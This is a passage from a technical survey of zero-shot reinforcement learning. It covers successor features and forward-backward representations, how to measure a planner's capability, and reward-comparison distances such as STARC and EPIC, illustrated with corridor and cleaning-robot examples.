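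In this case R̂ equals R*, so we attribute all the regret to capability under both ways of splitting it. The capability score is 0 because Left is the worse of the two available policies. The system perfectly optimises a different reward, with 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.8 for C. The system produced this reward by regression, and the owner didn't supply it, so the regression counts as part of the planner. If we treated this reward as the given one, we would conclude that the planner was flawless and the reward was wrong.

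This failure is easy to miss because the system chooses wrongly only when r(A) lies between 0.9 × r(C) and r(B) + 0.9 × r(C). An evaluator who never rewarded B would give the system a perfect score.

Adding a third feature that marks B would solve the problem. With the features in the order A, B, C, Left would then have successor features (1, 0, 0) and Right would have (0, 1, 0.9). But marking every possible goal in a continuous space would take infinitely many features. Barreto and colleagues note that a designer can represent any reward function exactly by using it as one of the features, but this only works for rewards the designer knows in advance.

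With a coarser set of features, the system's choice can also depend on the training data. Suppose one feature marks A and the other marks both B and C, so that Right has successor features (0, 1.9). The rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and 1.05 for C, which makes Left the better choice. If B and C are equally common in the data, the regression gives the second feature a weight of 0.525. The calculated value of Right is just under 1, and the system correctly goes Left. If C is three times as common as B, the weight rises to about 0.79 and the calculated value to about 1.5, so the system goes Right. The reward function and features are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who reports p(R) for such a system should also say what data it used.

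*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantee is possible even for rewards that the features can't represent exactly, but such guarantees can be very weak. In a later version of the bound, the loss from inexact representation is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the represented reward. For the corridor, this bound is 20 × 0.5 = 10, while the actual loss is 0.22.

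Ollivier looked for the features that give the best average performance on reward functions that aren't known in advance. He considered three kinds of task, which were reaching a random goal, collecting random rewards spread over all states, and collecting a few rewards scattered at random. The same features were best for all three. When the environment is deterministic and the discount factor γ is close to 1, they capture long-range information about the reward and lose fine local detail. His result assumes the agent stays close to a reference policy, and he doesn't provide an algorithm for learning the features.

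### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021) wanted a system that would learn its own features. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, they start from the successor measure, M, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. In the corridor, the entries for A, B and C are (1, 0, 0) after Left and (0, 1, 0.9) after Right. For any rewards, an action's value is the sum of each room's entry multiplied by that room's reward.

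In a large environment, M is an enormous table, and every policy has its own. The forward-backward method compresses these tables into two learned functions:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

The forward vector F summarises where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π_z, which picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. The backward vector B summarises how an agent can get to s′. Both vectors have d entries. The share of the training data that comes from s′ is ρ(s′).

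Training uses no task reward:

1. Collect transitions from the environment by any method of exploration.
2. Draw a random z, a transition from s by action a to s′, and an unrelated state x from the data.
3. Adjust F and B to reduce the average of [F(s, a, z) · B(x) − γF(s′, π_z(s′), z) · B(x)]² − 2F(s, a, z) · B(s′).
4. Repeat with new draws.

Touati and colleagues' version uses this loss. The last term raises the predicted visits to the state the agent reached. The squared term keeps the prediction for every other state close to the discounted prediction one step later. This later prediction comes from a slowly updated copy of the network, as in the training of successor features. An additional loss fixes the scale of B, because doubling B and halving F would otherwise leave every prediction unchanged.

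When the reward function arrives, the system multiplies each state's reward by its backward vector and averages over the data:

z_R = average of R(s) × B(s)

In each state, the agent then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_R) · z_R. If the task is to reach a single state, z_R is that state's backward vector. To make the agent avoid other states on the way, a user can subtract a multiple of their backward vectors from z_R.

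If the compression is exact, the resulting policy is optimal for any reward function. The proof is short:

1. Multiplying predicted visits by rewards gives values, so F(s, a, z) · z_R is the value of action a under reward R for an agent that follows π_z afterwards.
2. Setting z to z_R gives the values for the policy that the system is about to use.
3. By definition, this policy picks the action with the highest of those values in each state.
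4. Policy improvement therefore can't change it, and a policy that policy improvement can't change is optimal.

In the corridor example, suppose rooms A, B and C are equally common in the data, so ρ is 1/3 for each. With d = 2, the backward vectors can be (1, 0) for room A, (0, 1) for room B and (0, 0.9) for room C. The forward vectors at the start are (3, 0) for Left and (0, 3) for Right. They don't depend on z here, because the agent has no further choice to make. For room C after Right, multiplying the dot product of the forward and backward vectors by ρ gives 3 × 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.9, which is correct.

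With the owner's rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.8, the task vector is

z_R = 1/3 × (1, 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 1/3 × (1, 1.22)

Left scores 1 and Right scores 1.22, so the agent goes Right. Two hand-picked features failed, but these two numbers are enough because the second combines B and C in the proportions in which the agent visits them after going Right. The agent would need a third number to predict the step from B to C correctly, but it has no choice to make there.

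Using too few numbers causes the same kind of failure as before. With d = 1, the closest fit to the two actions (if training weights them equally) keeps the entries for Right and gives room A a backward vector of 0. A reward in A alone then produces z_R = 0, so the system can't tell the two actions apart. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that the system treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. In their experiments, about 100 numbers were enough for navigation, although the system blurred rewards locally.

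There is also a guarantee for imperfect training. If the average error in the compressed table is at most ε, the policy's return falls short of the best possible return by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that limit is 30ε times the largest reward.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, doubt that practical systems come close to the ideal. They prove that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are pairs of state and action, and a continuous environment has infinitely many pairs. With fewer numbers, the error in the predicted best values is arbitrarily large for some reward functions.

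They also question whether training converges to the right answer. F depends on the policy, and the policy depends on F, so the usual proof of convergence doesn't apply. They tested this in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the exact answer. After 100,000 training steps, the forward-backward system still had errors in its predicted visits and its policies. This is a poor sign in such a small environment, though they make clear that it doesn't prove the method can't converge.

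Their alternative, one-step FB, learns F and B only for the fixed policy that collected the data. This removes the circularity, and training reached the exact answer within 40,000 steps in the three-state environment. However, the system then improves on that policy only once, so it may not reach the best policy when finding it takes several rounds of improvement.

Any evaluator can use one of their checks, even without knowing the best policy. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, shouldn't change which policy is best, so if the system's policy changes, something is wrong. Adding a constant is a valid test only if every run has the same length. In the corridor, adding a positive constant favours Right, because that route enters two rooms instead of one.

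Another weakness is that the standard formula for z_R can select a poor policy even when the system has already learned a better one, according to evidence cited in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method starts from the standard z_R and searches for a better vector using returns estimated from the existing data, without retraining F or B. A capability score for a forward-backward system therefore measures F, B and the method of choosing z together, so a better method can raise the score of the same trained networks.

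### Three sources of error

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) organises these methods by two questions. The first is whether the system learns the values of actions directly or builds them from parts, as successor features and forward-backward representations do. A direct method compresses the reward function into a vector and trains one network to produce values from it. For example, Functional Reward Encoding uses a transformer to turn a sample of states and their rewards into such a vector. However, two different reward functions may get the same vector, and then one set of values can't be right for both.

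The methods also differ in whether training involves rewards. Learning successor features for a fixed library of policies needs no rewards. Forward-backward training has no task reward, but each random z represents an arbitrary reward function, so Di Ventura and colleagues call it "pseudo reward-free".

They also divide the loss of a zero-shot system into three parts:

- Reward error arises when the system can't represent the reward function exactly. The corridor system's failure with room B is entirely of this kind, because its successor features were correct and it chose the best action for the reward it had represented.
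- Inference error arises when the system can't work out the best policy from what it has learned, for example because the library doesn't contain the policy that the task needs.
- Approximation error arises because training produces imperfect networks.

They calculated all three in a grid of four connected rooms with 104 states. The features for the successor-feature methods marked blocks of neighbouring squares. With more features, the blocks became smaller and the reward error disappeared. The forward-backward method had no reward error at any size, but it had a large inference error. As d grew, its inference error shrank and its approximation error grew. The methods had similar total losses, so none had a clear advantage.

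All of this happens inside p, so all three errors reduce capability, including the one called "reward error".

The framework also includes a stricter definition of "zero-shot". A method has instant extraction if the work of producing a policy doesn't increase with the number of policies the system has learned. Forward-backward representations with the standard formula meet this condition, but searching through a library of policies doesn't. Di Ventura and colleagues treat the condition as one end of a scale, because it is unclear how much searching a method can do and still count as zero-shot.

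### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Every objective so far has been a sum of rewards for individual steps, but some objectives don't have this form. Suppose the owner of the corridor wants the agent to check both sides equally often over many runs. If Left and Right have different values, an exact planner always takes the better one. If she makes the two values equal by setting the rewards to 0.9 for A and 1 for C, alternating still scores no higher than going Left every time.

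*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends the forward-backward method to objectives that can be any differentiable function of how often the agent visits each pair of state and action. These objectives include exploring as evenly as possible, imitating someone whose behaviour varies, and collecting rewards within limits. The paper's counterexample to the standard method has one state and two actions, and the objective is to make the choice between them as unpredictable as possible. The best policy takes each action half the time. A forward-backward system can meet every condition of its definition and still never produce that policy, because every reward function has an optimal policy that always takes the same action.

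Soft FB adds a bonus for unpredictability during training, so it learns random policies as well as nearly deterministic ones. After rescaling, the length of the vector z controls the randomness. A zero vector gives a policy that picks every action with equal probability, and the policy becomes nearly deterministic as the length approaches 1. With exact training and enough capacity, the learned family provably contains a policy as close to optimal as desired for any objective of this type.

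The proof doesn't provide a method for finding that policy. There is usually no formula for z, so the system has to search for it. In one set of experiments, the system drew 1,024 random vectors, estimated the visits each would produce, and kept the one with the best score. The search worked better with a separate model for predicting visits, which requires additional training. Bagatella and colleagues point out that a practical system will learn only some of the policies in the theorem, because covering all of them would require infinitely long vectors.

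Capability can also be measured separately from alignment for these objectives. The system takes in an objective f instead of a reward function, and the evaluator measures regret under f. If an owner's wishes have this form, no ordinary reward function fully expresses them, so if the system accepts only ordinary rewards, the reward it receives is bound to be somewhat wrong.

### Rewards at test time and rewards in training

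An agent trained on one fixed reward function fits the description p(R) = π only loosely. The finished agent takes in states and returns actions, but has no input for a reward function. Suppose it was trained with rewards of 1 for A and 1.05 for C, and learned to go Left. If the owner later decides that C is worth 1.2, the agent will still go Left. The agent never received the new reward, so its choice is not a planning failure.

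Here the map from reward to policy is the training procedure, including the algorithm, the network, the data and the number of training steps. To find p(R) for a second reward function, an experimenter has to train a second agent, usually from scratch. A capability score therefore describes the procedure rather than the agent. Two runs with the same reward function can also produce different policies, so the experimenter needs several runs for each one.

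Other systems fall in between:

| System | What it takes to change the reward | Rewards it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | Planning again | Any |
| Learned model of the environment with a planner | Planning again, using the model | Any, as far as the model is accurate |
| Successor features | A regression | Weighted sums of its features |
| Forward-backward representation | An average over the data | Any in theory, a limited family in practice |
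| Goal-conditioned agent | Naming a new goal | Only "reach this state" |
| Agent trained on one reward | Training a new agent | Any, but one per agent |

A learned model with a planner isn't zero-shot, because it has to plan after it receives the reward, but it does take the reward as an input. A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal as an input, but it can't accept a reward that gives some value to many different states.

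The distinction affects what an owner can do about a wrong reward. If the system receives its reward at test time, she can correct the reward and get a new policy at once. If developers used the reward in training, correcting it requires more training, and the old reward may not reliably predict what the agent will do in new situations.

Zero-shot systems involve both kinds of reward. The random vectors used in training stand for reward functions, but nobody chose them to express what people want. They helped produce the planner, so an evaluator shouldn't compare them with R*. They do affect capability. Di Ventura and colleagues expect universal successor features and forward-backward representations to fit worse on reward functions far from those used in training.

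## Measuring how well a system optimises the reward it is given

The always-idle robot scores 0 under one reward function and 1 under another, so a capability score from a single reward says little about a planner. An evaluator needs a set of test rewards and the same procedure for each of them:

1. Write down the test rewards before running the system.
2. Give the system one of them, R, and keep the policy p(R) that it produces.
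3. Run the policy often enough to estimate its return under the same R.
4. Find the best and worst returns that any policy could get under R, or stand-ins for them.
5. Work out where the policy's return lies between the two.
6. Repeat for the other rewards, then report the mean, the spread and the lowest score.

Step 5 uses this formula:

score(R) = (J_R(p(R)) − worst) / (best − worst)

The true reward R* can be on the list, but only as one more test reward.

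In step 2, the system often receives the reward as a sample of states, each with its reward value. Touati and colleagues supplied 10,000 states per task in most of their tests, and other researchers have used about half as many. An evaluator should report the sample size, because a smaller sample makes it harder for the system to infer the reward.

The spread in step 6 is between rewards. Many papers report only the spread between repeated training runs, which shows how reliable the training is but can't reveal a reward on which every run fails.

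### Both ends of the scale

Published results often divide the system's return by the best policy's return and leave out the worst policy's. This can overstate the system's capability. In the corridor with two doors, when A is worth 1 and C is worth 1.2, an agent that goes Left collects 1 and the best policy collects 1.08. The agent gets 93% of the best return, but its capability score is 0 because it took the worse of the two doors.

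A percentage also changes when someone adds a constant to the reward. Under R*, the second-best robot earns 2 out of a possible 10, or 20%. If every action gave 10 more reward, it would earn 12 out of 20, or 60%, for the same choice. Its capability score is 0.2 in both cases.

If the best and worst returns are almost equal, small errors in step 3 become large errors in the score, so the evaluator should drop or flag that reward.

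In a small environment, an exact planner can find both the best and the worst policy. In a large one, nobody knows the best policy, so researchers usually substitute an agent trained on that one reward. An agent trained on −R can substitute for the worst policy. Touati and colleagues used two versions of TD3, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. Online TD3 gathers its own experience by acting in the environment. Offline TD3 learns from the same recordings as the zero-shot system, with the task's rewards added.

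The choice between the offline and online agents as the reference changes what the score means. A system measured against the offline agent isn't marked down for gaps in its data, because the reference agent has the same gaps. This makes comparisons between training methods fair. The online agent is the better reference for someone deciding whether to rely on a finished system, because they should care about the gaps too.

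### Three rewards for the cleaning robot

Suppose an evaluator tests the cleaning robot's planners on the true reward R*, the given reward R̂ and a third reward that assigns 0 to Clean, 4 to Hide and 10 to Idle.

| Planner | R* | R̂ | Third reward | Mean of the three | Mean with negatives added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second-best | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.5 |

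If the evaluator had used only R*, the robot that always cleans would have looked perfect. It does badly under the third reward, but its mean score is still higher than that of the second-best planner, which at least responds to its input. This is because Clean happens to do well under two of the three rewards on the list.

Adding the negative of every reward to the list stops luck from affecting the score of a planner that ignores its input. Negating a reward swaps its best and worst actions, so an action that scores s under R scores 1 − s under −R. Such a planner takes the same action under both rewards, so its two scores average exactly 0.5 whatever rewards are on the list.

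The second-best planner, whose mean was 0.47, also scores exactly 0.5. There are three actions, and reversing their order leaves the middle one in place, so this planner also takes the same action under R and −R. A mean of 0.5 can therefore come from a planner that never responds to the reward or from one that responds to it without benefit. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to check whether the behaviour changes from one reward to another. Across the original three rewards, the second-best planner chooses Idle, then Clean, then Hide, while the other robot chooses Clean every time.

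By scoring every policy under every test reward, the evaluator can also find a minimum for each regret without knowing the best policy. The second-best planner idles when given R*, for a return of 2. But it cleans when given R̂, and cleaning returns 10 under R*, so its regret under R* is at least 8. The same comparison gives a regret of at least 2 under R̂ and at least 6 under the third reward. In this example, these minimums equal the true regrets.

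This check takes little extra work in a larger environment. If the evaluator's recordings include everything the rewards depend on, the 16 sets of runs for 16 tasks can each be scored under all 16 reward functions, giving 256 scores without any new runs.

### Choosing the test rewards

A capability score supports claims only about rewards like those tested. Most published tests use tasks that an engineer might want, such as making a simulated body stand, walk, run or flip. There are few of these tasks, and developers know them in advance.

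It also helps to include variants that differ in one detail. A good variant changes which policy is best, not just the numbers. For example, a reward in room B changed the best policy for the corridor system that had no feature for that room.

Random rewards avoid the evaluator's own preconceptions, but they are often poor at telling policies apart. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, show why. Their concern is training, where most methods draw a random vector z of length 1 in d dimensions and treat it as the weights of a reward. Each policy has its own discounted total for every feature. Let V be the variance of these totals between policies, added up over all the features. For a random z, the variance in return between policies is on average

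V / d

The agent's body and surroundings limit what it can do, so V stays bounded as d grows and the differences in return shrink towards zero. With V fixed, going from 50 to 1,000 dimensions makes the variance 20 times smaller. Most random rewards then give nearly the same return for everything the agent can do, and noise hides the differences it should learn from. An evaluator who draws test rewards this way will also find only a narrow gap between the best and worst returns.

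Bendib and colleagues' remedy is to take the training rewards from the data:

1. Cut stretches of random length out of the recorded behaviour.
2. Add up the discounted features along each stretch and scale the resulting vector to length 1.
3. Fit a smooth probability distribution to these vectors.
4. Draw z from that distribution during training, and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

They tested this on three simulated bodies with several ways of learning features. Sampling rewards from the data did better than uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as well in the other two, with an average gain of 20%. Its performance stayed fairly stable as the number of dimensions rose, while performance with uniform sampling dropped sharply and came close to complete failure on two of the bodies at 750 and 1,000 dimensions. Mixing some uniform rewards back in usually made the results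 worse.

These gains depend partly on the test tasks, which were ordinary movements such as walking and jumping. Bendib and colleagues point out that their training rewards suit such tasks. They also acknowledge that the method may neglect behaviour that is possible but rare in the recordings. The gain could well be smaller, or absent, on tasks that require such behaviour.

The evaluator needs to know how the test rewards relate to the training rewards. For forward-backward systems, *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) limits the guarantee of an optimal policy to task vectors within the training distribution. ("Behavioral foundation model" is a common name for a zero-shot agent trained on a large and varied set of recordings.) Scores on familiar and unfamiliar rewards need separate means, because a combined mean would be misleading and depend mostly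 on how many of each the evaluator included.

### The 2022 benchmark

Touati and colleagues' study, which first appeared in 2022, set the pattern for later tests. It compared forward-backward representations and ten versions of successor features, each with a different way of learning features, on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. A two-legged Walker had to stand, walk, run and flip; a Cheetah had to walk and run in both directions; and a four-legged Quadruped had to stand, walk, run and jump. The remaining task was to reach 20 different goals in a Maze.

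All the methods learned from fixed recordings, so that differences in exploration wouldn't affect the comparison. The recordings came from three exploring agents, RND, APS and Proto. The researchers ran every combination of task, method and recording with ten random seeds.

Each result is a percentage of offline TD3's return on the same recordings. Forward-backward representations averaged 81% overall and 85% on the RND recordings. Laplacian features, which capture how states connect through the agent's movements, came second with 74%. No other method did consistently well across tasks and recordings.

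The overall figures are averages over environments, so the Maze task counts for a quarter of the total and each Walker task for a sixteenth. A different weighting could change the numbers, although the top two methods were also the only ones that performed well in all the environments. All the environments were deterministic, and Touati and colleagues warn that the conclusions may not apply to ones with random events.

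### Worse data and worse observations

The recordings in that study came from agents built to explore. Recordings from real equipment usually come from controllers doing one job, so they are smaller and less varied. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, examined how forward-backward systems perform on such data. As the data got smaller and poorer, the systems' predicted returns rose, while the returns they achieved were low.

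This happens because the system looks for the action with the highest predicted value, and the data can't correct predictions for actions that were never recorded. In one demonstration, the researchers deleted every leftward movement from the Maze recordings. The remaining data still had enough information to reach two goals, but the standard system reached neither. A "conservative" version, which lowers the predicted value of unrecorded actions during training, reached both.

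Jeen and colleagues then tested the methods on 17 tasks with samples of 100,000 recorded steps. The conservative versions did better overall than the standard method, and no worse on large, varied datasets. An evaluator can treat a predicted return far above the measured one as a sign of this fault. Step 3 has to run the policy instead of relying on the system's own estimate, because that estimate can be far too high.

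In his doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) then studied systems with unreliable observations. He added random noise to the Walker's observations and fed them to different parts of a forward-backward system. When the noise reached only the backward network, which turns the reward into a task vector, the system misidentified the task. When it reached only the forward network and the policy, the system identified the task correctly but misidentified its current state. When it reached all three, the system made both errors. To address this, he gave the networks a memory of recent observations and actions.

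All these faults lower the capability score, so the score alone doesn't show which one is present. An experimenter with access to the parts can repeat the test with clean observations for the backward network only. If the score recovers, the system was misreading the request. The thesis also tests bodies with different mass and damping from those in training. A capability score is specific to the environment as well as to the set of rewards used in the test.

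### How the standing of the methods has changed

The forward-backward method performed best in 2022 and has since become the method that newer ones try to beat. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) named two newer ways of learning features, Hilbert representations and proto successor measures, as the state of the art. Hilbert representations arrange states so that the distance between two of them reflects how long the agent takes to travel from one to the other. Proto successor measures describe the future state visits of every policy as a weighted mix of shared components.

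Later that year, *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) trained the features together with the network that predicts them over the long run. Across 65 tasks and 13 datasets, covering locomotion, navigation and object handling, the method matched or beat the best earlier ones, with its clearest advantage when the agent saw only camera images. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported that their simpler one-step version of the forward-backward method raised performance by 24% on average across eight environments with direct state readings and two with images. The gain is striking because the method improves only once on the policy that collected the data.

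Asadulaev and colleagues use the original forward-backward method, Hilbert representations and TD-JEPA as baselines on 16 tasks, with the RND recordings. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) traces the development of such models from successor features to TD-JEPA, and notes that researchers have extended them to humanoid robots.

These results don't reliably rank the methods. Developers of the winning method ran every comparison that has a headline figure, including the 2022 one, since Touati and Ollivier had invented the forward-backward method. The percentages also can't be combined, because the studies differ in their tasks, data and baselines. For example, an 81% score in one study and a 20% gain in a later one don't imply a score of 97%.

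### Scores that mislead

A high score is weak evidence of capability if the rewards are easy to optimise. Touati and colleagues were surprised that many methods did well on the Quadruped tasks, including successor features built on the output of an untrained network. If random features do well on a task, a high score on it doesn't show that a system has learned good features. Di Ventura and colleagues suspect more generally that the standard benchmarks hide weaknesses in how methods represent the environment.

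Scoring every policy under every reward helps identify easy tasks. The exact cleaning robot scores 1 with the policies made for each reward, but those policies average 0.23 under the other two rewards. If they had averaged 0.9 there, the robot's perfect score would have been very weak evidence of its capability.

A weak reference agent inflates the score too. Offline TD3 did very badly on all the Quadruped tasks with the Proto recordings. If the best possible return is 1,000 but the reference agent reaches only 250, a system that reaches 200 scores 80% despite behaving poorly. Jeen and colleagues' conservative systems even outperformed reference methods that had seen the task in training, so the return of an agent trained on one reward isn't an upper limit. It is safer to use as the reference the highest return any policy has achieved under that reward, including the tested system's policies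 for other rewards. The scores will then fall whenever somebody finds a better policy, so an evaluator should publish the raw returns as well.

The hardest problem to notice is a reward that the system's features can't represent. In the Maze, the agent's two coordinates describe its position perfectly, but successor features built on them fail because a weighted sum of the coordinates can only reward going as far as possible in some direction, and most goals are in the maze's interior.

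Better features may only change which rewards the system fails on. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of n squares on which the agent steps left or right. Two features, the cosine and sine of the agent's angle around the ring, are enough to reach any chosen square by an optimal route, so an evaluator could test all n goals and report a perfect score. The system can still fail if the owner would be equally happy with either of two opposite squares. If the recordings cover the ring evenly, the two goals cancel out in the regression and both weights come out as zero, which leaves the system with no preference between left and right on any square.

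An evaluator who knows the features can check for this by calculating how much of the variance in each test reward the features explain. For the pair of opposite squares, they explain none of it, which guarantees trouble. A low but nonzero figure is harder to interpret. On a ring of 12 squares, the two features explain only 18% of the variance in a reward for reaching one square, yet the system still reaches that square perfectly.

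## Measuring how closely the given reward matches what people want

The cleaning robot's owner values Clean at 10, Hide at 0 and Idle at 2, while the designer's reward gives them 8, 10 and 0. To measure how closely the reward matches the owner's values, an evaluator has to turn the difference between these two lists into a number, which depends heavily on which differences the evaluator counts.

### Three tests that fall short

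Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, consider three simple tests and reject them all.

The simplest measure is the numerical distance between two lists of values, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. This distance depends on the units. If the owner multiplied her values by 100, she would still rank every policy the same way, but her new list would be about 1,000 away from the old one. If she divided them by 100 instead, the result (0.1, 0, 0.02) would be only about 0.2 away from (−0.1, 0, −0.02), which ranks every policy in the opposite order.

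An evaluator could also check how accurately R̂ predicts the true reward on a test set, but this measures accuracy only on data like the test set. Optimising R̂ changes what the system does, and may take it into situations the test set hardly covers.

The remaining test is to train a policy on R̂ and score it under R*, which researchers call the rollout method. The result fills one cell in the table of true returns, for the actual planner with the given reward. Training takes a lot of compute, and a low score can come from either the planner or the reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a high score can also be misleading. Suppose a user ranks three places A, B and C in that order, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and gets a perfect score. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C,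 the place the user likes least. An exact planner would prevent low scores caused by poor planning, but the agent in this example would still get a perfect score with the wrong reward.

### Changes that never affect the ranking

A good distance should be zero whenever two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues use a theorem that lists the changes to ignore. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by some combination of these changes:

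- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′.
- Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same. For example, if an action leads to two rooms equally often, rewards of 2 and 0 are equivalent to 1 and 1. Rewards for impossible steps can change freely.

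In the corridor with two doors, Left gives a reward of 1 in room A, and Right gives no reward in room B and 1.2 in room C. The discount factor is 0.9, so the return from Right is 1.08. If room B has a potential of 5 and the other rooms have a potential of 0, the reward for entering B becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the reward for the step from B to C becomes 1.2 − 5 = −3.8. The return from Right is still 4.5 + 0.9 × (−3.8) = 1.08.

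Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it. The two cancel out, so shaping can't change which policy is best. Designers use it to give a learner earlier feedback. A bonus without the matching penalty would not be potential shaping, and it could change how policies rank.

### Standardise, rescale, measure

STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues calculate in three steps.

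1. Replace each reward function R with a standard version c(R), which is the same for all reward functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide c(R) by its size, so that scaling has no effect. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to carry out the first step is a formula they call value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. The evaluator picks any fixed policy, such as choosing at random, and works out V(s), the return that it can expect from each state under R. Then

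c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the next state and E averages over the possible next states. This is how much better or worse it is to take action a once, and then follow the fixed policy, than to follow the fixed policy from the start.

In the corridor, an agent that picks a door at random gets an average return of 1.04. Relative to that average, Left is worth −0.04 and Right 0.04. The step from B to C is worth 0 because the agent has no choice there. The shaped rewards of 1, 4.5 and −3.8 give the same three numbers, so their distance from the original rewards is zero.

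For the third step, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, take half the straight-line distance, so the result lies between 0 and 1:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. For c(R) they use the shortest list among all the equivalent ones. The cleaning robot acts only once, so this means subtracting the mean:

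- The true reward (10, 0, 2) has a mean of 4 and becomes (6, −4, −2).
- The given reward (8, 10, 0) has a mean of 6 and becomes (2, 4, −6).

Both lists have a length of √56. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 12 − 16 + 12 = 8, so the cosine of the angle between them is 8/56 = 1/7. Half the distance between the rescaled lists is √((1 − 1/7)/2), or 0.65. Identical rankings score 0, opposite rankings score 1, and unrelated rewards, which are at right angles to each other, score 0.71. The designer's reward scores only slightly better than an unrelated one.

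This distance also corrects a weakness in the reward-first alignment part of the regret. When the designer raises the reward for Clean from 8 to 10.1, that part drops from 10 to 0, but the distance falls only from 0.65 to 0.58, because the given reward for Hide is still far above the one for Idle and almost equal to the one for Clean.

### EPIC, DARD and the dispute over the environment

STARC improves on an earlier distance by Gleave and colleagues, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC standardises a reward function with this formula:

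C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The evaluator draws the states S and S′ and the action A independently from chosen distributions. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the third by the same amount, so the shaping cancels out. The second term does the same for s′, and the last one removes any constant. The distance then depends on ρ, the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps:

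D_EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2)

For the cleaning robot, this is 0.65 again. The two distances can differ once the agent moves between states, because EPIC makes no use of how the environment works. Gleave and colleagues wanted this independence because a reward function may go into use in an environment that nobody has seen yet. They proved that the regret from optimising R̂ perfectly, instead of R*, is at most

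16K × ‖R*‖ × D_EPIC / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the sample covers the steps that the two optimal policies take. With a uniform sample, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 4,096 for an environment with 32 states and 4 actions. The guarantee can therefore be very loose.

Skalse and colleagues object that this bound covers only optimal policies, while real planners usually stop short of the optimum. When the robot's given reward for Clean is 10.1, an exact planner always cleans, so its regret is zero. But a robot that cleans 99% of the time and idles otherwise collects 9.999 under the given reward. Switching to always hiding the dirt would raise that to 10 while reducing its true return from 9.92 to 0.

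STARC's upper bound covers every such switch. If R̂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J*(π₁) − J*(π₂) ≤ U × (max J* − min J*) × d(R*, R̂)

where U is a constant for the environment, and max J* and min J* are the best and worst true returns. There is also a lower bound. For some pair of policies that R̂ ranks this way, the loss is at least another positive constant, L, times the same range and distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only within constant factors.

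Skalse and colleagues also show that an EPIC bound can cover all pairs of policies, but it still scales with the size of the reward function, ‖R*‖, instead of the range of returns, which they argue is what matters. If most of the reward comes from steps that the agent can't influence, ‖R*‖ is large even when the best and worst policies have similar returns, and the bound could hold even if the agent loses all the reward it can affect.

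EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and Gleave and colleagues had already explained that no distance can give one for arbitrary environments. If the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever action it takes, every policy earns the same, so even the worst reward function causes no regret. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance for one particular environment, and in the random environment that distance is always zero.

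However, a STARC distance applies only to that environment. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because VAL needs only samples of what happens after each action, and an evaluator can take them from the environment where the system will work. This reasoning holds when that environment is available, but otherwise EPIC's independence from the environment is useful despite its weaker guarantee.

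EPIC's independence causes another problem with learned rewards. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues note in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that the formula evaluates rewards for steps between all pairs of states, including impossible ones. Recordings of a home robot never show it teleporting across a room, so a reward function learned from them is likely to give that step an arbitrary value.

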